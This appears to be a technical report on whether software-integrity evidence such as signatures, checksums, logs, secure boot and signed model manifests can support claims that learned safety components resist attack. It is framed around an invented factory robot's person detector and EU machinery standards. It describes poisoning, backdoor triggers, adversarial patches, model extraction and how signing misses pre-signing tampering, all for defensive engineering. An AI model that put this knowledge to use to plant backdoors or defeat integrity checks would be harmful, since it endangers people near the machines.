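# Evidence of integrity and resistance to attack for learned components in safety-critical systems

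## Learned safety components, integrity evidence and three kinds of attack

Safety-critical systems are machines, vehicles and industrial plants in which a malfunction can injure or kill people. Software now provides much of the protection in these systems. For example, a controller reads a sensor, detects a dangerous situation and stops the machine. Manufacturers record which version of the software each machine runs, who approved it and when anyone changed it. They also sign the files cryptographically so that a machine can reject files from anyone else. These records and checks are integrity evidence, and new EU machinery law requires some of them.

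In some newer designs, a model fitted to data does the detecting. A part whose behaviour comes from such a model is a learned component, and it has weaknesses that conventional software lacks. Attackers can tamper with the training examples, hold up a pattern that makes a working model miss a person, or query the model until they can build a copy. The EU's AI Act names attacks of these kinds. A manufacturer that holds signatures and approval records may reasonably hope that they also count as evidence of resistance to these attacks. To use them that way, the manufacturer has to claim that the component keeps a stated property against a stated attacker with stated means. This is a resistance claim, and the question throughout is whether integrity evidence can support it.

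### A robot that stops for people

A factory might use a mobile robot to carry parts between workstations. A camera on the front of the robot sends images to a neural network, a model made of many adjustable numbers called weights. The network marks any person in each image. Other code estimates the person's distance and sends a signal to a safety controller, which cuts power to the wheels if the person is too close. Stopping for a person is the robot's safety function, a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

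The robot is invented, but its parts appear in published work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a working factory cell in which a neural network uses three-dimensional sensor data to estimate how much of the space around a workstation is occupied. The robot stops if the estimate exceeds 0.1% in the inner zone, and slows to 70% of normal speed if it exceeds 0.1% in an outer zone that reaches 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. The developers present the monitor as a research prototype and leave certification for later work. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes an orchard robot that is closer to industrial practice, with camera and laser-ranging detectors that feed a safety controller with a high formal rating. It also advises against one candidate camera method that had worked poorly in field tests.

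The network is only part of the learned component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a study of a sign detector for an aircraft's forward-facing camera, separates the model from the processing before and after it. The system in that study collects results from twelve successive images and confirms a sign only when enough of them contain a detection. If our robot works the same way, an engineer who raises that confirmation threshold can make it stop later, or not at all, without changing the weights, so a record that identifies only the weights file does not identify the whole component.

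The robot's response when the network detects nothing also matters. In the camera system of *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025), a period without any detection produces the command "normal", and the robot carries on. Conventional safety engineering tends to favour stopping. *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft second part of the International Organization for Standardization's machine-control standard ISO 13849, lists among its basic principles that a machine should reach its safe state by releasing energy, unless the loss of energy is itself dangerous. A broken wire stops a machine built that way, but a failure to detect a person does not, because the network's output is the same as for an empty aisle.

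### Where the attacks enter

The robot's model is trained on photographs of factory floors in which annotators have drawn boxes around people. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the boxes. Developers often start from weights that someone else has published. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), for instance, uses a publicly released pose-estimation model, without retraining, to track where operators stand, and uses those positions to set protective zones. Training produces a weights file, which an engineer installs along with code and settings. The installed model then takes in images and outputs detections.

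| Stage | What the maker or user handles | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | Images, boxes around people | Poisoning, by adding or altering images or labels |
| Training | Published weights, training code | Poisoning, through a supplier's weights or changed code |
| Weights file and installation | The file, thresholds, settings | Poisoning, by editing the weights; theft of the file |
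| Camera input | Live images | Evasion; showing the trigger of a backdoor |
| Output | Detections, confidence scores | Confidentiality attacks, by repeated queries |

The definitions come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive systems, such as a person detector, separately from generative ones, such as a chatbot.

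A poisoning attack interferes with a model during training. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which Vassilev and colleagues note can usually be detected from ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions on a few chosen inputs, while a backdoor changes them only when a particular trigger appears. In the first published example of a backdoor, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them, and the classifier learned to associate the patch with the label they had chosen. A robot with such a backdoor could pass every acceptance test and still drive at a person wearing a badge bearing the trigger. To carry out this attack, the attacker has to tamper with the training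 data and later get the trigger in front of the camera.

Evasion attacks happen after deployment and don't change the model. The attacker alters an input slightly, often too little for a human to notice anything odd, in a way that changes the model's output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it can be a physical object. Researchers have misled road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on real signs. They have also fooled object detectors like the robot's, though this is harder because the pattern has to work across many candidate boxes and at different distances, angles and light levels.

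Confidentiality attacks obtain the model, its training data or facts about that data. Vassilev and colleagues class them all as "privacy" attacks, as is customary in their field. Model extraction recovers information about the architecture or the weights. Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records, membership inference establishes whether a given record was among them, and property inference recovers a general fact about the set, such as the share of examples with some sensitive attribute. These are real losses for a factory whose training images show its own staff and production lines. Extraction also matters for the stop function, because it is often a step towards another attack. An attacker who starts with only query access (the black-box case) and then learns the architecture and weights can mount white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system.

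Energy-latency attacks, another family in the NIST taxonomy, fit none of these classes but are still relevant to the robot. They use inputs that make the computation slower or increase its power consumption. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, explains that the specification of a safety function must state a permitted response time. A correct detection that arrives after that time is a failure, so a resistance claim limited to wrong outputs would not cover it.

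### Two meanings of "integrity"

Security engineers and safety engineers use the word integrity differently. Software integrity means that nobody has altered the software or its data without authority. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity as the probability that a system satisfactorily performs its required safety functions "under all the stated conditions" within a stated period, as reproduced in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. The entry *safety integrity* (2017) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses "ability" instead of "probability" and adds a stated operational environment. *IEC61508 Guide* separates requirements for what the safety function does from requirements for how likely it is to do it.

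Engineers grade safety integrity on two scales. One is the safety integrity level (SIL), which expresses how dependable a safety function must be. It runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest, and each step up requires a lower likelihood of dangerous failure.

Performance levels (PLs) serve a similar purpose for machine control systems, ranging from PL a to PL e, the highest. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the first part of the machine-control standard, assigns each level a range of dangerous failures per hour.

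*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the factors that determine a performance level: the redundancy of the architecture, the mean time until a channel fails dangerously, the fraction of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and resistance to faults that disable several channels at once. These factors all concern equipment failures, not a person deliberately trying to keep the robot moving. DGUV points out that the 2023 edition of the standard does not cover IT security, although it acknowledges that security can affect safety functions and refers the reader to other documents. Its software section also has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. A performance level therefore applies only under stated conditions, and it does not measure resistance to a sticker designed to fool the system unless those conditions include one.

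A high rating can also apply to the wrong part of a safety function. The controller proposed for the kiwifruit robot has PL e and SIL 3, but a safety function runs from the sensor through the logic to the output. The standard's preferred method adds up the dangerous-failure frequencies of the subsystems along the way, and an excellent controller adds very little to that total. If nobody can defend a figure for the camera network, the total is missing a term that the controller's certificate can't supply.

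Either property can hold without the other. A robot may run exactly the approved software and still detect people badly because the approved model was poor, while another may detect people well after a technician has installed an unauthorised update. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" in a further sense, to mean forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants. By that definition, a sticker that hides a person violates the detector's integrity even if the software is exactly as the manufacturer shipped it. Below, "integrity evidence" always means evidence that the software is unaltered and of its history.

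### Checksum, hash and signature

Most integrity evidence relies on three techniques. To see how they differ, suppose a weights file holds only the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5.

A checksum is a short value calculated from the data. The simplest is the sum, here 54, which the manufacturer stores next to the file. If a memory fault turns the 7 into a 9, the robot adds up the numbers at start-up, gets 56 instead of 54 and does not drive. Safety engineering routinely deals with such accidents, and the draft second part of ISO 13849 adds a table on transmission errors and an annex on soft errors, which are transient faults that corrupt stored data without damaging the chip. But an attacker can easily get past this check. They can change the 7 to a 9 and replace the stored 54 with 56, or leave the 54 alone and also lower the 30 to 28 so that the sum stays the same. Practical checksums use better formulas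 than addition and catch far more accidents, but the formulas are public, so anyone can recompute the checksum after changing the data.

A cryptographic hash is also a short value that anyone can calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same value. This blocks the substitution shown in the example with the 28, but it does not stop an attacker who replaces both the file and the stored hash. The reference value therefore has to be stored where the attacker cannot change it, such as in an approval record kept outside the robot.

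A digital signature removes that dependence on a protected copy of each hash. The manufacturer hashes the file and processes the result with a private key, a number that only the manufacturer holds. The robot carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Our attacker can still change the 7 and recompute the hash, but cannot produce a signature that the robot will accept. This works as long as the private key stays secret and nobody has tampered with the robot's public key or its signature-checking code.

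If an attacker poisoned the training images months earlier, the manufacturer trains on them and signs a file that already contains a backdoor. The check then correctly succeeds at every start-up for the life of the robot, because the file has not changed since it was signed.

### From a record to a claim

That case suggests testing any item of integrity evidence by asking exactly what the record establishes and what further premise is needed to conclude that the component resists attack.

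Suppose an entry in the robot's log records that signature verification succeeded at 06:00 on a Monday. If the log is genuine and the checking code is sound, the entry shows that the weights file at 06:00 was identical to one signed by someone with access to the private key. To conclude that nobody had replaced the file since its release, the manufacturer also needs to establish that the key was secret and that the signed file was the approved one. An auditor can examine both premises by reviewing key storage and the release procedure.

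The claim that the model contains no backdoor also requires that the weights were clean when the manufacturer signed them. That depends on the photographs, labellers, suppliers and training code, and the log entry provides no evidence about these. Model poisoning, as NIST defines it, can happen before or after signing. Verification detects edits an intruder makes to the weights after signing, but if a supplier altered them before the manufacturer received them, it protects the altered version. A hash likewise detects only changes made to a dataset after it was hashed, which is why Vassilev and colleagues suggest provenance and integrity mechanisms for datasets once they have been cleaned.

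A claim that the detector resists evasion still needs evidence that it finds people when an attacker can print a pattern of a given size and knows a given amount about the model. The signature helps a little by tying the file in the robot to the file tested in the laboratory. Without that link, the test results might describe a different model. The signature does almost nothing for confidentiality, since anyone who obtains a signed file can read it as easily as an unsigned one.

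These premises also differ in how well supported they are. Cryptographers have spent decades studying the problems that make signatures hard to forge. Vassilev and colleagues report that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and that many defences are in use because they appear to work in practice, which leaves them exposed to newly discovered attacks.

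## What EU machinery law requires a machine to record and protect

From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer that sells the factory robot in the EU will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Annex III lists mandatory safety requirements, and much of the integrity evidence that machine makers hold will come from two of them: point 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, and point 1.2.1, on the safety and reliability of control systems.

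### The duties in Annex III

Point 1.1.9 requires that connecting another device to the machine, or communicating with it remotely, not lead to a hazardous situation. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by the compliance software vendor IBF Solutions, takes this to cover every interface and any internet connection. On the robot, that means the port for the technician's laptop, the factory's wireless network and the connection to the manufacturer's update server. Hardware that gives access to critical software also needs protection.

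The manufacturer has to identify the software and data on which compliance depends, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The Regulation doesn't name a technique. A checksum at start-up may be adequate for a machine with no connections, but it is hard to justify for one that downloads updates. The machine also has to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and supply that information at any time in an accessible form, so an inspector standing next to the robot should be able to find out which detector it is running.

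The machine must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration. It must record a routine update by the manufacturer's technician as well as a change made by an intruder. Someone still has to work out from this record which changes were improper.

Point 1.2.1 more broadly requires control systems to withstand external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. This duty concerns how the control system behaves under attack, including attacks that don't change software.

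Point 1.2.1 also sets two retention periods. The tracing log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into use must stay available for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year.

These records would help investigate different kinds of accidents. If the robot hits someone because an intruder replaced its weights two months earlier, the tracing log should show the replacement. The log will not show an attack that uses a printed pattern to hide a person from the detector, since nobody changed any software. The only trace might be in the decision data, and whether the law requires the robot to keep any depends on how "self-evolving" is interpreted.

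### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Suppose the manufacturer trains the person detector, freezes its weights and ships the robot, so the model learns nothing in the factory. Article 3 of the European Union's text of May 2026 defines 38 terms, but "self-evolving behaviour" is not among them, so it does not settle whether this detector qualifies. The one-year recording duty depends on the term. So does compulsory assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks conformity, for two categories of product: safety components, and machinery with embedded systems, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions.

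*UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG, says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body. This broad reading has some merit, because a frozen detector's behaviour also came from machine learning and is as hard to inspect as that of a model that keeps learning. A legislator worried about opaque safety software would have reason to include both.

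The narrower reading fits the words better. The broad one makes "self-evolving" redundant, because "using machine learning approaches" would cover the same products without it. Gowling WLG also describes the related design duty as keeping a machine within defined limits while its behaviour evolves during operation, which makes little sense for a model that can't change during operation. On the narrower reading, a frozen detector is not self-evolving. Retraining it at headquarters and sending out a new version doesn't make it so, because the manufacturer makes that change.

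Components that are only partly frozen are harder to classify. If the robot adjusts its own confidence threshold each week using recent images, its weights stay fixed but its safety behaviour changes without anyone deciding that it should. That looks like partially self-evolving behaviour.

Industry associations appear to consider the matter unsettled. They asked that compulsory assessment of these categories not begin until at least 24 months after the Commission's application guide settles the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed this request. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, the editors were still working on the guide's coverage of AI, and the guide will not be binding. Later in 2026, the EU amended the Regulation to align it with the AI Act.

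A manufacturer with a frozen model can reasonably conclude that the duty to keep decision data for one year doesn't apply. Keeping the data would still be wise, because it may be the only evidence to investigate after an evasion attack.

### prEN 50742 and its status

The Regulation sets out what a machine must achieve and leaves most of the methods to standards. The relevant standard is prEN 50742, *Safety of machinery – Protection against corruption*, a December 2025 draft from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. It is meant to cover point 1.1.9 and the parts of point 1.2.1 on external influences and the tracing log. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) wrote in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* that it should suit everything from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools and lifting platforms. The requirements address software in general rather than trained models,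 which is unsurprising given that range.

The December 2025 draft, whose public enquiry closed on 27 February 2026, is no longer the latest text. IBF Solutions reported that by 5 October the committee had dealt with the comments and CENELEC had sent a final draft, FprEN 50742:2026, to the national standards bodies for the last vote. Under CENELEC's procedural guide, *Formal Vote*, the working group prepares the final draft from the enquiry version, so much of the text has probably survived. But IBF Solutions doesn't identify the clauses that changed, and its summary still describes the 2025 draft. A manufacturer should check any clause of that draft against the final text before relying on it.

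In April, CENELEC was aiming to publish in October 2026 and hoped for formal citation before January 2027. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that this left too little time, and asked the European Commission to postpone point 1.1.9 and the tracing-log duty until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The Commission replied in April that it foresaw no delay.

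### Intervention, corruption and critical data

"Intervention" is one of three terms whose definitions decide what the December 2025 draft covers. It means an action or event, legitimate or illegitimate, that changes software or data and so modifies or interrupts the machine's behaviour, temporarily or permanently. Firmware updates and changes to calibration data count. Opening a safety gate changes a variable inside the controller but doesn't count, because it is normal operation. Replacing a controller module with an identical spare doesn't count either. If the robot's camera has its own processor and comes with model weights already installed, a replacement camera is identical only if it has the same weights.

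Corruption is an "accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data potentially resulting in hazardous situations". This includes memory faults and intruders' edits, but excludes legitimate changes. If the manufacturer unknowingly releases a poisoned model as an approved update, installing it is an intervention that the robot should log. But the installation is hard to classify as corruption, because an authorised person installed exactly the file that the manufacturer meant to install.

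The draft defines critical data as "data whose manipulation can result in increase of hazard". This is the broadest of the three definitions, and taken literally it covers some things that the rest of the draft provides no way to protect.

The draft offers two equally valid routes to compliance, and the manufacturer chooses one. Approach A lists its own product requirements, and its separate clause on process consists of a diagram of risk assessment. Approach B is for manufacturers that already use IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems.

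### What the log has to contain

Under Approach A, the machine has to record changes to safety parameters, embedded safety software and application safety software, among other things. Each entry has to indicate the type of intervention and its place in sequence, for example with a timestamp or a count of machine start-ups. An entry can identify software by a version number or a checksum. The log also has to record its own deletion.

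An entry such as "embedded safety software changed to version 3.2, start-up 4112" would satisfy Approach A. It doesn't show who made the change, who approved it or why, so an intruder with a stolen password could leave the same entry as a technician with a signed work order. At the highest security level, the robot has to authenticate each user uniquely, so it can identify the account that installed version 3.2, but Approach A doesn't require it to record that account.

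The identification is weak as well. Someone who replaces the weights can leave the version number unchanged. A checksum is better, but an attacker can choose new weights that produce the same checksum, as in the earlier example with four numbers.

According to a note in the draft, the tracing log doesn't have to keep the software binaries. This is a sensible way to save storage, but four years after an accident an investigator might know that the robot had run version 3.2 and have no copy to test. A change description might partly explain what was different in conventional code, but looking for a backdoor in a detector requires examining the model or running it, so the manufacturer would have to archive every released set of weights outside the log.

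The robot doesn't have to record events that leave the listed data unchanged, such as a forged update that it rejects or the copying of its weights file.

Every record must be kept for at least five years, but another rule says the log must contain "as a minimum" the last intervention of each type. A designer who followed only the second rule might store just the latest intervention of each type. The robot's speed limit and its detection threshold are both safety parameters, so a harmless change to the speed limit would then erase the evidence that someone had raised the threshold. The five-year rule should prevent this, but the final text would be safer without the "as a minimum" rule.

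### Security levels for a safety function

Approach A grades protection by safety-related security level, or SRSL. The designer sets a level for each safety function after a threat assessment. Under a non-binding annex, the designer can estimate the attack potential from the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and how exposed the machine is. Low potential leads to SRSL1, moderate to SRSL2, and significant or critical to SRSL3. If the possible injury is reversible, the designer may sometimes go one level lower. SRSL0 is for completely isolated safety systems and adds no requirements.

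| Requirement | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication of users, processes and devices | Required | Required | Required, with unique identities |
| Authorisation of interventions | Required | Required | Specific privileges, for example by role |
| Integrity of software and critical data | Check at start-up, for example by checksum | Check at start-up and periodically | Cryptographic check at start-up and periodically |
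| Boot process | Integrity check at start-up | Integrity check at start-up | Secure boot |
| Exchanged information | Integrity check | Integrity check | Cryptographic protocol that rejects altered or replayed messages |
| Input validation | Defined boundaries | Syntax, meaning, format and data type | Strict checks that take context into account |
| Physical tampering | Detection, for example by a seal | Same | Same |
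| Authenticity of software and critical data | None | Check at installation, for example by signature | Check at installation by signature or equivalent |

The robot can crush someone, so the injury may be irreversible. If the robot takes updates over the internet, the draft points towards SRSL3, which it describes as suitable for connections to untrusted networks. Secure boot is then compulsory, which means each piece of software must check the next before running it.

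At SRSL1, an intruder who gets past the login and the authorisation step can replace both the weights and the stored checksum. The robot can still pass its start-up check because the draft requires no proof of who made the file. At SRSL3, the intruder would also have to get around the signature and the cryptographic check.

Stronger checks take time, and the draft rightly requires that security measures not impair functional safety. Its example is a cryptographic function that lengthens the response time of a safety function. Suppose a robot hashes a 200-megabyte weights file at 400 megabytes per second and the detector has to wait for the result. The check takes half a second, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres. The designer would have to run the check in the background or while the robot is stationary.

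Every row of the table concerns access to the component, the state of its files or the form of its inputs, not how reliably the detector finds people. A robot with a poor detector can therefore reach SRSL3 as easily as one with a good detector.

### The requirements taken from IEC 62443

Approach B applies all of IEC 62443-4-1, which covers secure product development, and selected requirements from the IEC 62443 parts on systems and components. Most of the selected requirements apply at level 2 of the standard's four-step scale. Level 2 assumes an intentional attacker with simple means, few resources and generic skills. Unlike the SRSL, the required level doesn't rise with the machine's exposure.

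For the machine as a system, the selection covers these areas:

- identifying users and enforcing their permissions
- recording auditable events, with enough storage for them and access to the log
- the integrity of communications, software and information
- validating inputs, and setting outputs to a predetermined state when normal operation fails
- dividing the network into segments
- withstanding denial of service and managing resources

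Components must meet further requirements, including protection against malicious code, resistance to physical tampering, control of diagnostic ports and integrity of the boot process. The draft's requirements on denial of service and resources come closest to covering the energy-latency attacks in the NIST taxonomy, but these requirements usually address network traffic rather than a camera image that takes too long to process.

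This approach can produce better logs. IEC 62443-4-2 requires an audit record to include the source of an event, and its selected requirement on non-repudiation requires a component to be able to establish whether a particular person took a particular action through its user interface. Two robots could therefore both comply with the draft even if only one could show whose account replaced the detector. That account belongs to whoever installed the file, who may not be the person who approved it.

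IEC 62443 has a separate heading for data confidentiality, but prEN 50742 selects no requirements from it, for systems or for components. Approach A has no confidentiality requirement either. This fits the draft's purpose, because copying a file doesn't alter the machine. But Vassilev and colleagues describe how a stolen model helps an attacker prepare evasion attacks, so copying can affect safety. A manufacturer could meet either approach and still leave the weights readable by anyone with access to the storage.

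### Hazards and the likelihood of attack

One of the draft's general statements about risk is that vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards. In machine safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy moving robot, and it exists whether or not the robot's software has a flaw. An attacker can only remove the protection against it. The draft notes this in the same sentence and therefore requires a threat assessment. The statement is a reasonable way to organise the work, because assessors can start from the hazards found in the ordinary risk assessment and then consider how an attacker could defeat the protection against each one.

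It can still mislead a designer, because the list of hazards may depend on the software working. If a software speed limit prevents the robot from ever tipping over, the designer may have left tipping off the list, but an attacker who removes the limit makes tipping possible again. The list therefore has to include hazards that exist only when software limits fail.

The other problem is that an attack can make misses more frequent. Suppose the risk assessment accepts that the detector misses one person in 10,000 by chance. An attacker with a working pattern can make it miss the same person every time, on every robot that runs the same model. The hazard is the same, but the miss rate is higher than the one the assessment accepted.

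The draft also says that nobody can predict whether someone will try to exploit a vulnerability, so the likelihood of being a target "shall not be relevant for the threat assessment". This is mostly a good rule. Factories have no reliable statistics on deliberate attacks against person detectors, and without the rule a manufacturer could dismiss any threat by arguing that nobody would bother. Resistance claims are likewise made on the assumption that there is an attacker.

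However, the draft doesn't apply the rule consistently. It bases the SRSL partly on the likelihood that an attempt succeeds, which is compatible with the rule. But it describes the levels in terms of attacks with "a reasonable likelihood of occurring" or "almost guaranteed to occur", and whether an attack occurs depends partly on whether anyone tries. The Regulation limits its duty to reasonably foreseeable attempts, so some judgement about what people are likely to do is unavoidable. The final text should state that the levels measure how easily an attempt would succeed.

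### The robot's weights, training images and camera

The weights file is the easiest of the three to classify. It isn't source code, which the European Union's definition limits to software in a programming language that humans can understand. It could be called embedded safety software, because the manufacturer supplies it and doesn't intend users to modify it, or a set of parameters for the program that runs the network. The choice hardly matters for protection, because point 1.1.9 covers both software and data. Changing the weights can increase the danger, so they are critical data, and the draft gives safety software as an example of critical data. The confirmation threshold and the image-processing settings are also critical data.

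The choice affects the log because the draft sorts interventions by type. The safest course is to record the weights as safety software, with their own version and cryptographic hash, rather than under a general entry for changed parameters.

The draft's requirements are harder to apply to training images. These also meet the literal definition of critical data, since manipulating them can produce a detector that ignores people, but the product requirements apply to machines. A robot can't verify at start-up a dataset that it doesn't hold, and its log only has to begin when the robot goes into service, after training is over. The draft also covers a machine's interfaces to external systems but not the systems themselves. If robots send images back for retraining, the draft therefore covers the robot's side of the link but not the training server.

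The draft could be read to cover training, because it lists development among the lifecycle steps it covers. Under Approach B, the development standard IEC 62443-4-1 requires controls on the development environment and on components from outside suppliers, and a manufacturer could reasonably extend these to datasets, labelling firms and published weights. But the standard was written for code, and the draft doesn't mention training data. Approach A gives even less support for this reading.

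The last case, a person carrying a printed pattern that makes the detector miss them, is probably not corruption. The camera has recorded the scene accurately, and nobody has modified any data that the machine holds. The draft treats opening a gate or interrupting a safety light curtain as normal operation, and standing in front of a camera is much closer to those actions than to a software update. The draft's remedy for corruption also requires something to compare the data with, such as an approved original, which a live image doesn't have. The argument on the other side is that the image is data, and the pattern manipulates it in a way that increases the danger.

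If an attacker replaces images on the cable between the camera and the processor, they alter exchanged information, and the cryptographic protocol required at SRSL3 should detect it. The protocol would not detect the printed pattern, because the camera's image of it is genuine and reaches the processor unaltered.

Input validation doesn't help much either. An image containing the pattern has the right dimensions, format and timestamp, and every pixel value is within range. The robot must also check meaning at SRSL2 and context at SRSL3, but a rule that could tell an empty aisle from one with a hidden person would itself be a better person detector. The most useful interpretation of "context-aware" would be a comparison with another sensor, such as a laser scanner that registers an object where the camera network detects nothing. An assessor could reasonably ask for that comparison, but the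 draft doesn't require it or include a test for it.

Point 1.2.1 of the Regulation is wider. The pattern is an external influence, and a manufacturer can foresee that someone might try one because researchers have published such patterns for years. Point 1.2.1 therefore plausibly requires the robot's control system to withstand it. But a manufacturer could follow all of the December 2025 draft without ever testing the detector on such a pattern.

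## Signatures, secure boot and remote attestation of a model

At SRSL3, prEN 50742 requires secure boot, a signature check or equivalent at installation, and a cryptographic integrity check that the machine repeats in service. These requirements suit firmware that comes as a single file. The robot's detector comes as a directory of files from several tools, and some of these files change form again after installation. The manufacturer must therefore decide which files to hash before signing.

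### Which files to cover

Suppose the manufacturer is preparing version 4.0 of the person detector. Apart from the weights, these files affect whether the robot stops:

- The preprocessing code resizes each image and rescales its pixel values before the network receives it. A version that swapped the red and blue channels would still run, but the network would probably find fewer people.
- The thresholds set how confident a detection must be and how many successive images must contain it.
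- The class labels are a short text file that translates the network's numbered outputs into names. If someone swaps "person" and "pallet" in this file, the robot treats every person as a pallet, although nobody has touched the weights.
- The runtime is the library that executes the network. A new release may round numbers differently, and a malicious copy could return any output at all.
- Quantised and compiled versions are new files made from the original model, and the robot usually runs one of these.

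Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs faster on small hardware. The quantised model has a different hash and can behave differently. In *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026), a study of memory faults in image classifiers, the 32-bit version of the ResNet-50 network classified 96.1% of the test images correctly and the 8-bit version 90.9%. Test results for one version would not apply to a robot that runs the other, even if both files had valid signatures. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tells producers to sign every derived model separately, including quantised ones.

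Compilation causes a similar problem. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the runtime loads the model and then compiles it for the graphics processor, so the signature covers the compiler's input, not the code the processor executes. A manufacturer can compile the model in advance for the robot's exact hardware, then test and sign the result. If the robot has to compile the model itself, the signed list should at least include the compiler and its settings.

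### Signing the files as a unit

If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine the version 4.0 weights with the thresholds from version 2.1, and every signature would still verify, although nobody had tested the combination. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a manifest, a single list that covers the whole collection. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry gives a file's path and its hash. Without the paths, an attacker could swap two genuine files undetected, such as the thresholds for a fast zone and a slow one.

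To verify the model, the robot checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file and compares each hash with its entry. If even one threshold has been altered, the whole model fails verification. CoSAI also allows a verifier to check only the files it uses, which is convenient when a download contains the same model in several formats. This option is risky on the robot because an installer that counts only the weights as "used" would accept an edited label file.

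*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) common format for such manifests. OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The signature can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights. The signer can use a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore.

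Sigstore is an open-source signing service that lets developers sign with an identity instead of a long-lived private key. The developer logs in through an identity provider, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signing. Anyone with an account can produce a valid signature this way, including an attacker, so the recipient, such as a robot, has to specify whose signature to accept. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes a claimed identity as one of its inputs.

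Signing matters more for models than for ordinary code because there is little else to check. Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights", sometimes with arbitrary code attached. A reviewer can read the lines that changed between two versions of a program, but comparing two versions of a model's weights shows only which numbers changed and by how much.

### Build provenance

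A signed manifest identifies the files and the signer but does not record how the files were produced. A build provenance attestation adds that record, which in CoSAI's scheme is a signed claim that a given model came from a given process with given inputs. For version 4.0, it might name the revision of the training code, the hashes of the dataset and of the published weights that training started from, and the server that ran the job.

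Two existing software tools provide the format. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for securing software builds, and its provenance attestations describe how an artefact was produced. The other, in-toto, defines a general statement that ties claims to an artefact's hash. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an issue on the model-signing project's GitHub page, the developer ralphbean points out that OMS signatures, SLSA provenance and bills of materials can all take the form of in-toto statements. A bill of materials lists a model's components, including its training datasets and any foundation model it is built on. The manufacturer could therefore issue three statements about the same version of the detector, each signed by a different team.

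Provenance is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a supplier announces that its published weights contained a backdoor, the manufacturer can search its attestations for the hash of those weights and find every robot model that started from them.

CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It suggests one attestation from the training process and another at publication. A mismatch between the two would reveal a change, provided that the manufacturer had recorded any deliberate step such as quantisation.

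### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Most published adoption is by organisations that distribute models. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the open-source signing tool in April, and the OMS specification followed in June. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signed models with the uploader's identity at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

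Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's model-signing software came out in October 2025, and its package listing, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), classes it as alpha, an early stage of development. A manufacturer that plans to support robots for fifteen years would have to consider whether it could maintain the software itself.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so its signature doesn't cover the earlier period that worries CoSAI. Customers have to download the signature and the public certificate and run the verification tool themselves. They get the certificate from the same online service as the model, so an intruder who controlled that service might replace both. A robot maker could reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and building it into the robot's update software.

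### From installation to start-up

CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. On the robot, the update program would do the first check and the detection program would do the second at every start-up. The second check detects changes to the model if someone opens the robot and edits its storage after installation.

Neither check helps if an intruder has replaced the checking program with one that always reports success. Secure boot addresses this by starting from code that is very hard to change, usually in read-only memory. That code checks the signature of the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the process continues with the software loaded after it.

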